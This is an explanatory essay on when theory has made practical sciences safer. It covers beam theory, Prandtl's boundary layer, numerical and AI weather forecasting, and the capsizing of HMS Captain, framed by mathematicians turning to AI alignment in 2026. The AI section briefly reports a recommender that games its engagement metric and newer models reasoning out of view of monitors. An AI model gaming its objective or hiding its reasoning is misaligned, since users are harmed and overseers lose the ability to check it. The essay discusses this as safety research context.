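# What history shows about when theory makes an empirical science safer and more predictable

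## What would it mean for theory to make a science safer, and why ask it of AI?

Most technical fields began with trial and error. Masons built cathedrals, engineers ran steam boilers and physicians fought epidemics long before anyone could calculate much about arches, steam or contagion. Theory came later. In some fields, people then began to foresee failures and design around them. In others, practitioners had mostly solved the problem before the theory was ready. Elsewhere, they trusted the theory too much and people died, or they ignored it and carried on as before.

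Artificial intelligence has grown in much the same way. Engineers build the largest AI systems mainly by experiment and cannot explain in detail how those systems reach their answers. In 2026, a number of prominent mathematicians offered to help. How much to expect of them depends partly on facts about AI and partly on what theory does for practical fields in general, and there is a long historical record of the latter.

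### A plank across a ditch

A theory is a set of stated assumptions from which people can derive consequences about a system, usually by mathematics. Suppose someone lays a wooden plank across a ditch two metres wide and stands in the middle. The plank is 20 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres thick, and the person weighs about 800 newtons (80 kilograms, near enough). The textbook theory of beams gives the greatest stress in the wood, meaning force per unit of area, as

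3PL / (2bh²)

where P is the load, L the span, b the width of the plank and h its thickness. That comes to 4.8 megapascals. If this kind of wood breaks at 24 megapascals, the plank should hold until the load reaches 4,000 newtons. The safety margin is the distance between the load or disturbance that people expect a system to meet and the one at which it fails. For the plank it is 3,200 newtons, though an engineer would more often speak of a safety factor of five.

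Several of the assumptions behind the formula are false. The theory treats wood as the same throughout, but real wood has knots. It also treats wood as stretching in proportion to the force on it, which is no longer true when the wood is close to breaking. The calculation treats people as standing still, but they bounce. Each of these assumptions is an idealisation, which means that people know it is false of the real system and make it anyway so that they can do the mathematics.

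Whether an idealisation does harm depends on where people use it. The simplest beam theory ignores shear, the tendency of the wood's layers to slide past one another. This leaves out about 1 per cent of the sag in a plank forty times as long as it is thick, but roughly two fifths of the sag in a softwood beam only five times as long as it is deep. The theory therefore has a domain of validity, the range of conditions in which its predictions hold to a stated accuracy. A user cannot tell from the formula's result whether a beam falls outside that domain, and has to learn the limit from a fuller theory or from loading some short beams.

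A safety margin allows for part of what a theory leaves out. A load applied suddenly, even without a drop, roughly doubles the stress on a plank, and a safety factor of five is enough to cover that and a knot or two in the wood. But the margin doesn't protect against failures outside the theory, such as the bank of the ditch giving way, which can happen however thick the plank is.

### Explanation, prediction and the power to change an outcome

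Beam theory explains why an overloaded plank splits from the underside at mid-span, where the wood stretches most. It also lets someone predict, before stepping on a particular plank, that it will sag by about 6 millimetres if the wood has ordinary stiffness. And it shows how to make a break less likely. Doubling the plank's thickness cuts the stress to a quarter, while doubling its width only halves it. Knowing this helps only someone who has a thicker plank and the time to fetch it.

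With planks, explanation, prediction and control come together, but often they don't. Plate tectonics explains why earthquakes cluster where they do, but it can't be used to predict when they will happen. Astronomers can predict eclipses to the second but can't change them. Safety ultimately depends on being able to change the outcome, but the outcome that matters is the harm, which people can sometimes reduce without changing the event that causes it. For example, nobody can move a hurricane, but people can leave if they have two days' warning.

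In the historical cases, from aircraft to cryptography, theory had four kinds of results. Sometimes it prevented harm, because someone calculated a danger and other people changed the design in time. Sometimes it came late and explained safety that practitioners had already achieved by other means. Sometimes it misled designers who relied on it outside the conditions where it was valid. Sometimes people didn't use it, even where it was right. The same theory can have different results at different times or for different users.

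What might separate them? Five questions are worth asking of each case.

1. Could people measure the theory's quantities on the real system? For the plank a tape measure, a scale and a spare piece of wood are enough. If nobody can find the value of a quantity in the real thing, nobody can tell how close the real thing is to failure.
2. Did anyone test the theory before lives depended on it?
3. Did its users know its domain of validity, or did they find the edge by crossing it?
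4. Could builders make the system fit the theory? A sawmill can reject knotty timber, and the assumption of uniform wood then becomes nearly true. Meteorologists have no such option with the atmosphere.
5. Did the people who used the theory answer for the result? An engineer who signs the drawings and may lose a licence has a reason to check the assumptions that the writer of a journal article lacks.

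These are candidates, and a few famous cases cannot prove them, especially because people remember triumphs and disasters better than ordinary outcomes (a selection effect).

### The alignment problem and two ways of working on it

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. It is hard because engineers do not write a modern system's aims into it line by line. They choose a measure of success and let a training procedure adjust billions of numbers until the system scores well, which it can do without doing what anyone wanted. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a content recommender whose builders want it to benefit users but leave "benefit" undefined and measure time spent on the platform. Content that leaves people angry or addicted then scores very well. Tsimerman, in *AI Safety and Mathematics*, points out that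 better security and wiser policy would not remove the difficulty, because directing a superintelligent system to act in ways people would call good is a further, extremely complicated problem.

Precision alone is not enough either. Levine imagines an AI tool that proves inequalities for mathematicians and must either return a proof that a computer can check or answer "unknown". That requirement is a good specification, meaning a statement of what a system must or must not do that is precise enough for someone to prove the system meets it. The tool can meet it and still fail its user by returning a correct proof of a weaker statement than the one the mathematician had in mind. This difference between what a proof establishes and what people need from the real system is called the specification gap. Levine's tool has other problems too. Its benchmark is full of short template problems, its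 training examples seldom include zero denominators, and its test problems reuse forms from the training set.

Many alignment researchers work by experiment. They build tests, read the text that a model produces while reasoning, or intervene on its internal activity and watch how its behaviour changes. These methods have the large advantage of applying to systems that exist, but they are also shaky. Levine describes the current technique for steering models from the inside as often brittle, and notes that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down for a monitor to read.

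Other researchers want theory first. A theoretical alignment agenda is a research programme that approaches alignment mainly through mathematics or conceptual analysis. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, from the British research funding agency ARIA, argues for one. It says that AI systems may come to anticipate and exploit situations beyond human experience, which would make empirical testing too unreliable to certify them, and it calls mathematical proof a "critical but underexplored" alternative. An experimenter can reply that a proof about an idealised agent certifies nothing about a real network. Both points seem right, and much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can make proofs about idealised agents apply to real networks.

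One result that Levine retells shows how wide that distance can be. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. In this result, the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove, in ordinary arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It isn't obvious that two FairBots would cooperate, since each needs a proof about the other first. But if a proof that both cooperate existed, each would find it and cooperate, and arithmetic is strong enough to verify that conditional. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb states that whenever arithmetic proves "if this sentence is provable, then it is true", it also proves the sentence. So the proof exists, and both programs cooperate. Mihály Barász, Paul Christiano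 and four colleagues proved this. They also showed that no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting against it, provided that arithmetic proves only true things about the programs.

The theorem is surprising, and it explains how cooperation is possible where classical game theory predicts defection. But it relies on severe idealisations, because the programs see each other completely and can search for proofs of any length. A later version by Andrew Critch caps the search and still obtains cooperation once the cap is large enough. How large the cap must be is an open problem on Levine's list. Until someone solves it, FairBot shows that cooperation is possible but gives no numbers, and we don't know under what conditions the result applies to actual AI agents.

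### Mathematicians move towards AI safety

Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced at the time that he would join OpenAI to work on AI safety. The news startled his colleagues. The year before, he had co-written a paper on ways AI might kill most or all of humanity. *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (BetaKit, 2026) reported that he considers AI safety the most important question of our time and thought he could best work on it inside a machine-learning laboratory. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes a further venture he announced in September, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in the San Francisco Bay Area, where he is co-founder and scientific director. The institute has no parent university or company and plans its first full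 research semester for January 2027. It will publish through lecture notes and blogs when peer review would be too slow.

Tsimerman told Be Giant that nobody yet has the right ideas for a safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are comfortable working where the answers are unknown. That is fair, but a mathematician working on an open conjecture usually has an exact statement of what would settle it, and nobody has that for safe superintelligence.

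Other mathematicians also issued appeals. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, announced that 42 mathematicians among the society's Fellows had written to its president about the danger. Green argues that mathematicians can see how fast AI is developing without relying on what the companies say. This is good evidence about speed, but it doesn't show whether mathematics will help. Levine's survey openly aims to recruit mathematicians. It is arranged by mathematical field so that readers can turn to their own, and its open problems need no background in AI safety. A mathematician who posts as alkjash, also recruiting, compared the situation to the Second World War and listed only successes: mathematicians' contributions to the atomic bomb, cryptography, ballistics, operations research and game theory.

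The appeals also have different aims. In *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Tsimerman (2026) promises explanation, calling mathematics critical to a precise and rigorous understanding of a technology's foundations. ARIA hopes for predictions reliable enough to certify a system. Levine wants mathematicians to change the systems themselves by designing architectures and training methods that learn the same tasks in a form people can understand. Explaining how AI systems work would not guarantee reliable predictions or more understandable systems.

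Mathematicians also have a reason to leave their current work, because AI systems now prove theorems that they had hoped to prove. In August OpenAI hosted about 40 mathematicians, with Tsimerman as a co-organiser, to discuss what would be left for them to do. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession* reported that the possibilities included the whole field pivoting to AI safety. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. About 70 per cent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, while 9 per cent said they had become more likely to. About three quarters expected AI to make a tenure-track job harder to get.

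The survey spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, and Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check, so the percentages are rough. It also measures readiness to leave mathematics, not how many respondents would move into AI safety. One respondent named AI safety as the main career change they were considering, if they became worried enough and believed it would make a difference. Several others wrote that the danger from AI made their worries about mathematics seem small.

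### The physicists of 2016

Ten years earlier, the funder Open Philanthropy had considered recruiting from physics. Its *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2016) records a discussion between Holden Karnofsky, who ran the organisation, and Kaplan, then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University and later a co-founder of Anthropic. They discussed research grants, a summer programme for undergraduates, and a two-day conference for a couple of dozen junior physicists and five to ten senior ones. Kaplan expected younger physicists to be the most open to changing fields. He thought established physicists might attend and spread the word but would be unlikely to move themselves.

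The movement of 2026 looks different in that respect, with a Fields medallist leading it. Funding has changed too. Kaplan guessed that it would take tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to change what scientists work on, and alkjash puts the funding already available for AI safety at hundreds of millions a year.

Kaplan's doubts have held up better. He warned that scientists tend to apply for grants that let them continue with essentially the same projects. The risk may be greater in mathematics, where almost any problem has an elegant variant that is easier to solve. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes a mathematician who argues that many open problems in AI safety are "substantively mathematical" and observes that his colleagues cope with heavy things by turning to "enticing little puzzles".

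Kaplan also expected physicists to ask why anyone was recruiting them rather than computer scientists. He did not think a research agenda, papers and some credible supporters would persuade them that the field mattered. They had seen people promote other subfields the same way, using research that later turned out to be wrong.

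## Why did exact equations of fluid motion take so long to help aircraft designers and forecasters?

Before the exact equations of fluid motion could help aircraft designers and forecasters, people had to find out which parts they could leave out, and where. Leonhard Euler published equations for a frictionless, or "ideal", fluid in the 1750s. The Navier–Stokes equations, which add viscosity (a fluid's internal friction), date from the first half of the nineteenth century. Aircraft designers got little from either before the First World War, and weather forecasters got no useful forecasts from them before 1950. Forecasters were partly waiting for computers, but aircraft designers didn't need computers, and the first useful computer forecasts came from equations much cruder than the ones that had failed nearly thirty years earlier.

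### A body that feels no drag

In 1752 Jean le Rond d'Alembert found that an ideal (frictionless) fluid in steady flow exerts no drag on a solid body. Conservation of energy explains why. If a submarine moved steadily against drag, its engine would do work on the water, and that energy would have to go somewhere. A frictionless fluid can't turn it into heat. In the smooth flow d'Alembert considered, the water also closes behind the hull exactly as it parted in front, so it carries no energy away. The drag must therefore be zero, with the pressure on the stern balancing the pressure on the bow.

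Anyone who has held a hand in a stream has felt the water push on it, but it was not obvious which of the theory's assumptions led to the false prediction of zero drag. According to *Genesis of d'Alembert's paradox and analytical elaboration of the drag problem* (2008), people blamed a lack of mathematical tools. In 1846, Adhémar Barré de Saint-Venant extended the zero-drag result to bodies of any shape and pointed out that neglecting viscosity might explain it. Even then, it was hard to see how the slight viscosity of air or water could make so much difference.

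Engineers needed to design pipes and ships, so they developed hydraulics as a separate subject with its own textbooks. Technical colleges taught it, while universities taught hydrodynamics as a branch of theoretical physics. Eckert's *Ludwig Prandtl and the growth of fluid mechanics in Germany* (2017) quotes a hydrodynamics textbook from 1900 that acknowledges the gap but dismisses most results of hydraulics as "empirical formulae with a very limited range of validity". That description was fair, but a formula that worked in a narrow range was more useful to an engineer than a general theory that predicted no drag.

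### Prandtl's thin layer

In 1901 Ludwig Prandtl, a mechanical engineer in a machine factory, inspected an exhaust system that cleared shavings and dust from the workbenches. The system wasted power because the air came away from the walls where narrow tubes opened into wider ones. He designed better joints, which his firm patented, but he kept wondering why a flow would leave a wall. He presented his answer to a congress of mathematicians in Heidelberg in August 1904, using photographs from a water channel he had built and, as Eckert observes, very little mathematics.

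Prandtl proposed that viscosity matters only close to a surface. Fluid touching a solid sticks to it, however low the viscosity, so the speed rises from zero at the surface to almost its full value a short distance away. In this thin region, called the boundary layer, the speed changes steeply enough to make friction important even in air. On a smooth plate one metre long in a wind of 15 metres per second, the layer is only about 5 millimetres thick at the downstream edge, as long as the flow inside it stays smooth.

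Prandtl could then treat the two regions separately. Outside the layer he used the ideal equations, which people knew how to solve. Inside it he used the Navier–Stokes equations without the terms that are tiny in a thin layer. Pressure hardly changes across the layer, so the ideal solution outside also gives the pressure on the body.

The same reasoning shows where the method stops working. Towards the back of a body, the pressure usually rises in the direction of flow. The slow fluid near the wall may not have enough momentum to keep moving against this rising pressure. If so, it stops and turns back, and the outer flow separates from the body and leaves a wake full of eddies. The wake carries off energy, and the pressures on the front and back of the body no longer balance, which creates drag. So users of Prandtl's theory could tell roughly where it applied from the theory itself, which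 was not possible with the simple formula for a plank.

Prandtl's assistant Georg Fuhrmann tested this in a wind tunnel that the Göttingen group had set up in 1908 to improve airships. He shaped six model airships so that he could calculate the ideal flow around them, then measured the pressures. The calculated and measured pressures agreed closely around the front of each model but differed at the stern, where Prandtl's theory suggested the flow would separate. The difference was larger for some shapes than others.

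Experiments revealed some effects before anyone had predicted them from the theory. In 1912 the drag figures for spheres from Prandtl's group at Göttingen differed greatly from Gustave Eiffel's in Paris, and the group thought Eiffel had left out a factor of two. Eiffel repeated his tests and found that drag drops suddenly above a critical speed, which the Göttingen tunnel could not then reach. Prandtl later explained that when the boundary layer becomes turbulent, it stays attached to the sphere for longer and leaves a smaller wake. In 1914 he demonstrated this by fixing a thin wire around a sphere to make the layer turbulent.

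### Three values for the lift of one plate

Lift was a harder problem because the ideal equations have more than one solution. One example is a thin flat plate, one metre from front to back, tilted at 5 degrees to a wind of 15 metres per second, and so wide that its ends have a negligible effect on the lift. Engineers describe the plate's lift by a coefficient, which is the lift divided by the product of the plate's area, half the air's density and the square of the wind speed.

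If the air simply closes up behind the plate, the lift is zero, just like the drag. Lord Rayleigh, the leading mathematical physicist at Cambridge, had assumed instead that the air leaves the plate at both edges and encloses a wake of still air. His formula for the coefficient of the force at right angles to a plate tilted at an angle α is

2π sin α / (4 + π sin α)

which at 5 degrees gives a lift coefficient of about 0.13.

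The third solution includes circulation. To find the circulation around a wing, go once round it on a closed path and add up the air's speed along the path, multiplied by the distance. If air moves faster over the top than underneath, the total is not zero. For a thin plate, the circulation is roughly the difference between the average speeds above and below, times the distance from front to back. Faster air has lower pressure, so this difference in speed produces an upward force. The lift on each metre of span is

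L = ρUΓ

where ρ is the air's density, U the speed of the wind and Γ the circulation.

The formula needs a value for the circulation, which Wilhelm Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Joukowski in Russia found by requiring the air to flow smoothly off the sharp rear edge. For a flat plate measuring c from front to back, this gives Γ = πcU sin α, which here is 4.1 square metres per second. With air at 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, the lift is 1.2 × 15 × 4.1, or about 74 newtons per metre of span, compared with only 17 from Rayleigh's formula. The lift coefficient is 2π sin α, or 0.55.

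At this angle, the circulation theory is clearly closer to the measurements. Thin plates that span a wind tunnel from wall to wall produce somewhat less lift than 0.55 implies, but several times what Rayleigh's formula gives. At steep angles, the circulation theory fails as well. At 20 degrees it gives a lift coefficient of 2.1, far more than a real plate can produce, because the air has broken away from the upper surface and the plate has stalled. Rayleigh's picture of the flow looks more realistic there, but his formula is still inaccurate. For a plate square to the wind, it gives a drag coefficient of 0.88, while the measured value is about 2, because the pressure in a real wake is well below that of the surrounding air.

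### Why Cambridge held out until 1926

*The Enigma of the Aerofoil* (Bloor, 2011) is about the dispute between British and German experts over these theories. As Fred Starr (2011) explains in a review of the book, the British objected that circulation can never start in a perfectly frictionless fluid. They were right, and the circulation theory assumed just such a fluid. Mathematicians at Cambridge and their colleagues at the National Physical Laboratory wanted to start instead from the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply to real air, but nobody could solve them for a wing.

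According to a review of Bloor's book in Flying, the British also wanted a theory that would work at any angle of attack, including the stall, while Prandtl concentrated on the small angles at which pilots actually fly. For those angles he could get simple formulas that designers still use.

The British knew about the German work but found it unattractive, according to Bloor's project summary, the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Rival Theories of Aerofoil, 1904–26*. He therefore rejects the explanation that the Germans just had a lucky idea, and looks for the cause in training. Most of the British experts were Cambridge mathematical physicists, while the Germans were engineers from technical colleges who were also good at mathematics. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester had proposed a circulation theory in the 1890s and sat on Britain's Advisory Committee for Aeronautics,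 but he could not persuade his colleagues and soon resigned. *Flying* blames snobbery, since Lanchester had gone to a technical school. Starr adds that he wrote obscurely and offered no calculations, which seems at least as good a reason for ignoring him.

The First World War also contributed to the delay. Kutta and Joukowski had dealt with wings of unlimited span, but Prandtl worked out what happens at the tips, where air escaping from below forms trailing vortices that reduce the lift. For a wing whose span is six times its front-to-back width, his theory lowers the predicted lift coefficient from 0.55 to about 0.41. During the war he explained the theory only in lectures and seminars. When an aeroplane manufacturer asked in May 1918 why some results cited no publication, Prandtl replied that there was none. He published after the war, and the American aeronautics committee NACA printed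 short versions in 1920.

Hermann Glauert, an Englishman with a German father, did much to win the British over to the theory. In new experiments, L. W. Bryant and D. H. Williams investigated the flow of air around a wing without free tips, and Geoffrey Ingram Taylor wrote an appendix connecting the lift to the circulation. Chapman (1925), in *Referee's report by Sydney Chapman, on an appendix to a paper*, recommended publishing Taylor's note in full. It came out in 1926, about when the British accepted the theory. Only a year earlier, Richard Southwell had told the Royal Aeronautical Society that "we have next to no idea" why a wing lifts, which was true if the explanation had to come from the equations of a viscous fluid.

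Manufacturers had built tens of thousands of aeroplanes by then, mostly without caring who was right. Starr thinks the delay kept designers outside Germany using thin, concave wings that were structurally and aerodynamically inefficient. Starr may be right, but it is hard to say how much of the German advantage came from theory, because the Göttingen group had also measured hundreds of wing profiles.

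### Richardson's 145 hectopascals

Pilots can stay within the angles where a theory of lift works, but forecasters have to predict whatever the atmosphere does. Around 1900 they drew maps of air pressure and extended the trends by experience and guesswork. In 1904 the Norwegian scientist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed measuring the state of the atmosphere and then calculating how it would change. His plan, described in *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling* (Lynch, 2007), had seven unknowns (pressure, temperature, density, humidity and three components of wind) and seven equations to match. He could not solve the equations numerically, so he proposed using charts instead.

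Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist, tried to calculate the weather from the equations. He replaced continuous rates of change with differences between points on a grid, then worked out by hand how pressure and wind would change at two places in central Europe. His result, published in 1922, was that surface pressure, normally around 1,000 hectopascals, would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, but the measured pressure had hardly changed.

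Richardson blamed his forecast's failure on the winds he had started from. That is closer to the truth than a popular explanation, numerical instability, in which errors grow from step to step because the steps are too long. Richardson's step was too long, but he took only one, so the errors had no chance to grow (*American Scientist*).

Surface pressure is the weight of the air overhead, and it rises when more air flows into a column than out of it. If the wind at every height enters one side of a column 200 kilometres across just 1.3 metres per second faster than it leaves the other, the surface pressure rises by about 140 hectopascals in six hours. In the real atmosphere, the inflows and outflows almost cancel, so a forecaster who adds up measured winds is trying to find a small difference that large errors can hide. Max Margules showed in 1904 that predicting pressure this way was bound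 to fail, as Lynch (2004) recounts in *Richardson's Forecast*.

Richardson's winds and pressures were also out of balance with each other. When that happens, the equations produce large, fast oscillations called gravity waves, which die down as the air adjusts. Richardson calculated the rate of change at one instant and extended it over six hours, so he treated a brief oscillation as a lasting trend. Lynch confirmed this diagnosis by repeating the forecast on a computer. He got a rise of 145.4 hectopascals with Richardson's own data, and a fall of 0.9 hectopascals after filtering the fast oscillations out of the data. Richardson's method was basically sound, but his failure and the amount of arithmetic discouraged others from following him.

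### Cruder equations and better forecasts

By the late 1940s, weather balloons with radio transmitters were reporting conditions high in the atmosphere, and mathematicians knew how short a time step had to be. The mathematician John von Neumann had started a meteorology project at Princeton to use the new electronic computers. Its leader, Jule Charney, simplified the equations so that gravity waves disappeared from them entirely. The group then went further and treated the atmosphere as a single layer in which moving air keeps its total spin:

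d(ζ + f)/dt = 0

where ζ is the air's spin relative to the ground and f the spin it has from the Earth's rotation. This is a drastic idealisation. It leaves out almost everything that people mean by weather, including rain, and according to Lynch nobody seriously believed that it could give accurate predictions.

In 1950 the group used it to make four 24-hour forecasts on ENIAC, an early electronic computer in Maryland. Each took about 24 hours to compute, so the computer only just kept up with the weather, but the large-scale patterns came out reasonably well. Models with several layers were consistently worse than the single-layer model, although by a fluke they had first seemed better on a severe storm from that November. American forecasters adopted the single-layer model for regular use in 1958.

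The German and American weather services went back to fuller equations, much like Richardson's, in 1966. By then they knew how to balance the starting data, and the American forecasts improved at once. The British Met Office had decided from the outset that single-layer models were not good enough, which is partly why it had no computer model in regular use until the end of 1965. In both forecasting and the study of lift, the British waited for a better theory while others used a worse one.

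The longest record of forecast skill, which covers American 36-hour forecasts, shows a steady rise from 1955 onwards. Three-day forecasts reached the skill of the earlier 36-hour ones about 15 years later, which fits the general rule that forecasts gain about a day per decade. ThatsMaths' *A Prescient Vision of Modern Weather Forecasting* (2022) reports that five-day forecasts had become as good as one-day forecasts were in 1982. Theory doesn't explain all of this improvement, because satellites also supplied far more data, and by 2006 forecasters' computers were about ten billion times faster than ENIAC. Forecasters also find out within days whether they were right and can try again the next morning, an advantage few other users of theory have.

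The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting data eventually ruin any forecast. Since the early 1990s, the main forecasting centres have run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting points. If 10 out of 50 runs produce a heatwave, forecasters can put its probability at roughly 20 per cent. Ensembles help users see when a forecast is unreliable, although they do not remove the limit on prediction.

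### Forecasts without the equations

In the 2020s engineers began to train neural networks to forecast the weather from past examples, without giving them the equations of motion. The networks produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor rather than a supercomputer, and on average they now often beat the physical models. They still depend a good deal on physics, because most of them learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model, and most start from a physics-based estimate of current conditions. That may change. *From observations to forecasts* (2026), from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes bringing into real time a system that forecasts directly from observations.

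Neural networks may struggle to forecast record-breaking weather, because a local record lies outside anything in their training data for that place and month. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared several networks with HRES, the European centre's single high-resolution physical forecast. It counted 162,751 heat records in 2020, treating each grid point and time separately. Most of the networks did better than HRES on ordinary weather, but HRES had smaller errors on record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. The networks' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their predictions had a soft upper limit.

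Some of this depends on how researchers score the forecasts. Engineers usually train these networks to minimise squared error, which favours predicting the average outcome. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34 or 40 degrees, the best prediction by that measure is 37, so the network never forecasts 40. HRES predicts one possible outcome instead, so it forecasts extremes more often. That gives it an advantage in any test that looks only at days when a record occurred. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and ran other tests, which also favoured HRES. But Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* that the ranking depends heavily on the measure. Their counts for heat records in 2022 show why.

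| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physical) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast (network) | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora (network) | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather (network) | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES misses fewer records but raises many more false alarms. It does worse than all three networks at longer range on a score that can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. Biegert and colleagues conclude that the forecasts contain roughly the same amount of information about extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), which corrects each model's systematic errors before scoring it, ranks GraphCast above HRES on every kind of record considered. A city deciding when to open cooling centres would have to weigh the harm of missing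 a heatwave against that of a false alarm.

Newer networks produce ensembles, which makes the comparison fairer. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them against the European centre's 50-member physical ensemble for 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39 to 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than any member of the physical ensemble had forecast, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for the better network, WeatherNext2. A standard statistical correction brought the physical ensemble's figure down to about the same level, but its probabilities for records were still less accurate than WeatherNext2's.

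The size of the two networks' lead is less certain, partly because it is hard to determine when a record has occurred. ERA5 contains about 623,000 heat-record cases for 2022 and the European centre's operational analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 are in both. When judged against ERA5, the networks lost much of their advantage and sometimes fell behind. When judged against 5,778 weather stations, they were ahead again, though by less than in the main comparison.

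Wessel and colleagues looked at only one variable in one year and leave open whether networks can forecast tropical cyclones or rain more extreme than any in the historical record. Several studies, including a 2025 evaluation of tropical cyclones by Mark DeMaria and colleagues, have found that networks persistently underestimate storms' strength. Prandtl could estimate where air would leave a surface, but nobody can yet calculate in advance where a network's forecasts will stop being reliable, so forecasters have to test it on one kind of weather after another.

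## When has a calculation shown a danger that experience had not?

A bad weather forecast in a trial harms nobody, but sailing a new ship until it capsizes, to find out how far it can lean, would endanger the crew. A calculation may then be the only way to see the danger beforehand, but it helps only if somebody finishes it in time and somebody acts on it. In August 1870, about two weeks before the warship HMS Captain capsized, the British Admiralty had a correct calculation of the ship's stability, but nobody sent it to the fleet.

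### Why a ship comes upright again

A ship's weight acts downwards through its centre of gravity. The water pushes up with equal force through the centre of buoyancy, which is the centre of the underwater part of the hull's volume. When the ship heels, or leans sideways, more of the hull goes under on the low side, so the centre of buoyancy moves towards that side. The two forces are then out of line and turn the ship back upright. The horizontal distance between them is the righting arm, and the arm multiplied by the ship's weight is the righting moment.

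At small angles, the upward line of the buoyancy crosses the ship's centre line at a nearly fixed point, the metacentre. Its height above the centre of gravity is the metacentric height, GM, and the righting arm at an angle of heel θ is

GZ = GM sin θ

Shipbuilders like this formula because they can measure GM in a dock, by moving known weights across the deck and seeing how far the ship leans. The French scientist Pierre Bouguer published the theory behind it in 1746. But Atwood, in *A Disquisition on the Stability of Ships* (1798), pointed out that Bouguer's rule holds only for very small angles, and gave a formula for larger ones:

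GZ = bA/V − d sin θ

Here V is the volume of the hull under water and A is the volume of the wedge that goes under as the ship heels. An equal wedge comes out of the water on the other side, and b is the horizontal distance between the centres of the two wedges. Finally, d is the height of the centre of gravity above the centre of buoyancy when the ship is upright.

Atwood's formula shows why the edge of the deck matters. While the ship's side is still going under, the wedge keeps thickening at its outer end, where added volume does the most to right the ship. Once the edge is under, water runs over the deck and there is no more hull on the outside to submerge. The first term then grows more slowly than d sin θ, so the righting arm shrinks, and the ship turns over when the arm reaches zero.

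### Low sides and a full set of sails

Captain Cowper Coles, a naval officer and inventor, wanted a warship with guns in revolving turrets, sides low enough to offer a small target, and masts and sails for crossing oceans. Edward Reed, the navy's Chief Constructor, objected to the low sides. Coles had supporters in Parliament and the press, and the Admiralty eventually let him design HMS Captain with a private shipbuilder, Laird. The deck was supposed to be 8 feet above the water, but the finished ship was so heavy that the deck was only about 6½ feet above it. The deck of HMS Monarch, the Admiralty's own turret ship, was 14 feet above the water.

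Reed, in *A Treatise on the Stability of Ships* (1885), compared the stability curves of Captain and Monarch, which plot the righting arm against the angle of heel. Up to 16 degrees, Captain's arm was slightly longer than Monarch's. Captain's arm peaked at just under 11 inches at 21 degrees, then fell to zero at about 54 degrees. Monarch's kept growing until 40 degrees, where it was twice Captain's maximum. Reed attributed the whole difference to the height of the ships' sides.

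Sailors who compared the ships at ordinary angles could therefore find nothing wrong with Captain. The simple formula would not have shown the danger either. The table applies it to Captain, using the measured metacentric height of 2.6 feet and a weight of about 7,900 tons, and compares the results with the figures the Admiralty calculated from the shape of the hull.

| Angle of heel | Righting moment from GM sin θ (foot-tons) | Admiralty's calculation (foot-tons) |
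|---|---|---|
| 14° | 5,000 | 5,700 |
| 21° | 7,400 | 7,100 |
| 31½° | 10,700 | 5,700 |
| 40° | 13,200 | 3,600 |
| 54⅓° | 16,700 | 0 |

A ship under sail can capsize well before its righting arm reaches zero. Suppose the wind pushes with 5,700 foot-tons, enough to hold Captain at 14 degrees. If a gust and a wave then roll the ship past 31½ degrees, the righting moment falls below the wind's push again, and the ship keeps rolling until it capsizes. The true limit is a little further, because the push weakens somewhat as the sails lean over. On the afternoon of 6 September 1870, the admiral commanding the fleet recorded an average heel of 11 to 13 degrees aboard Captain, with the edge of the deck level with the sea. The ship capsized in a squall shortly after midnight. Nearly 500 men died and 18 survived.

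### Who knew about the curve?

*The loss of HMS Captain in 1870*, a collection of reports from The Times, includes most of the evidence given at the court-martial. Laird had calculated the ship's righting moment only up to 10 degrees, the greatest steady heel the firm expected. Its designers judged from the drawings that stability would keep increasing for some time after the deck edge went under, and it did, but only for about seven degrees.

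Nathaniel Barnaby, one of Reed's assistants, had worked out the general danger by 7 September 1867, exactly three years before Captain was lost. He was examining a proposal to cut down old warships until their decks were 3½ feet above the water, then give them turrets and sails. Reed presented the argument to the country's naval architects in *On the Stability of Monitors under Canvas* (1868). But nobody did the same calculations for Captain, which was already under construction.

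In February 1870 Laird asked the Admiralty to measure the ship's centre of gravity. The Admiralty wanted to finish the speed trials first, so Frederick Barnes, another of its constructors, did not do the test until 29 July. Hugh Burgoyne, the ship's commanding officer, watched the ship lean to 6 degrees and said it would go no further. Barnes told him that another 80 tons of ballast on deck would roughly double the angle. Captain sailed on 4 August, and Barnes finished the curve about 23 August. Critics later said he could have finished the curve in a day. D. K. Brown, a naval architect who had used Barnes's method by hand, thought the complaint unjust (quoted in Naval Gazing's *HMS Captain Part 2*, 2021).

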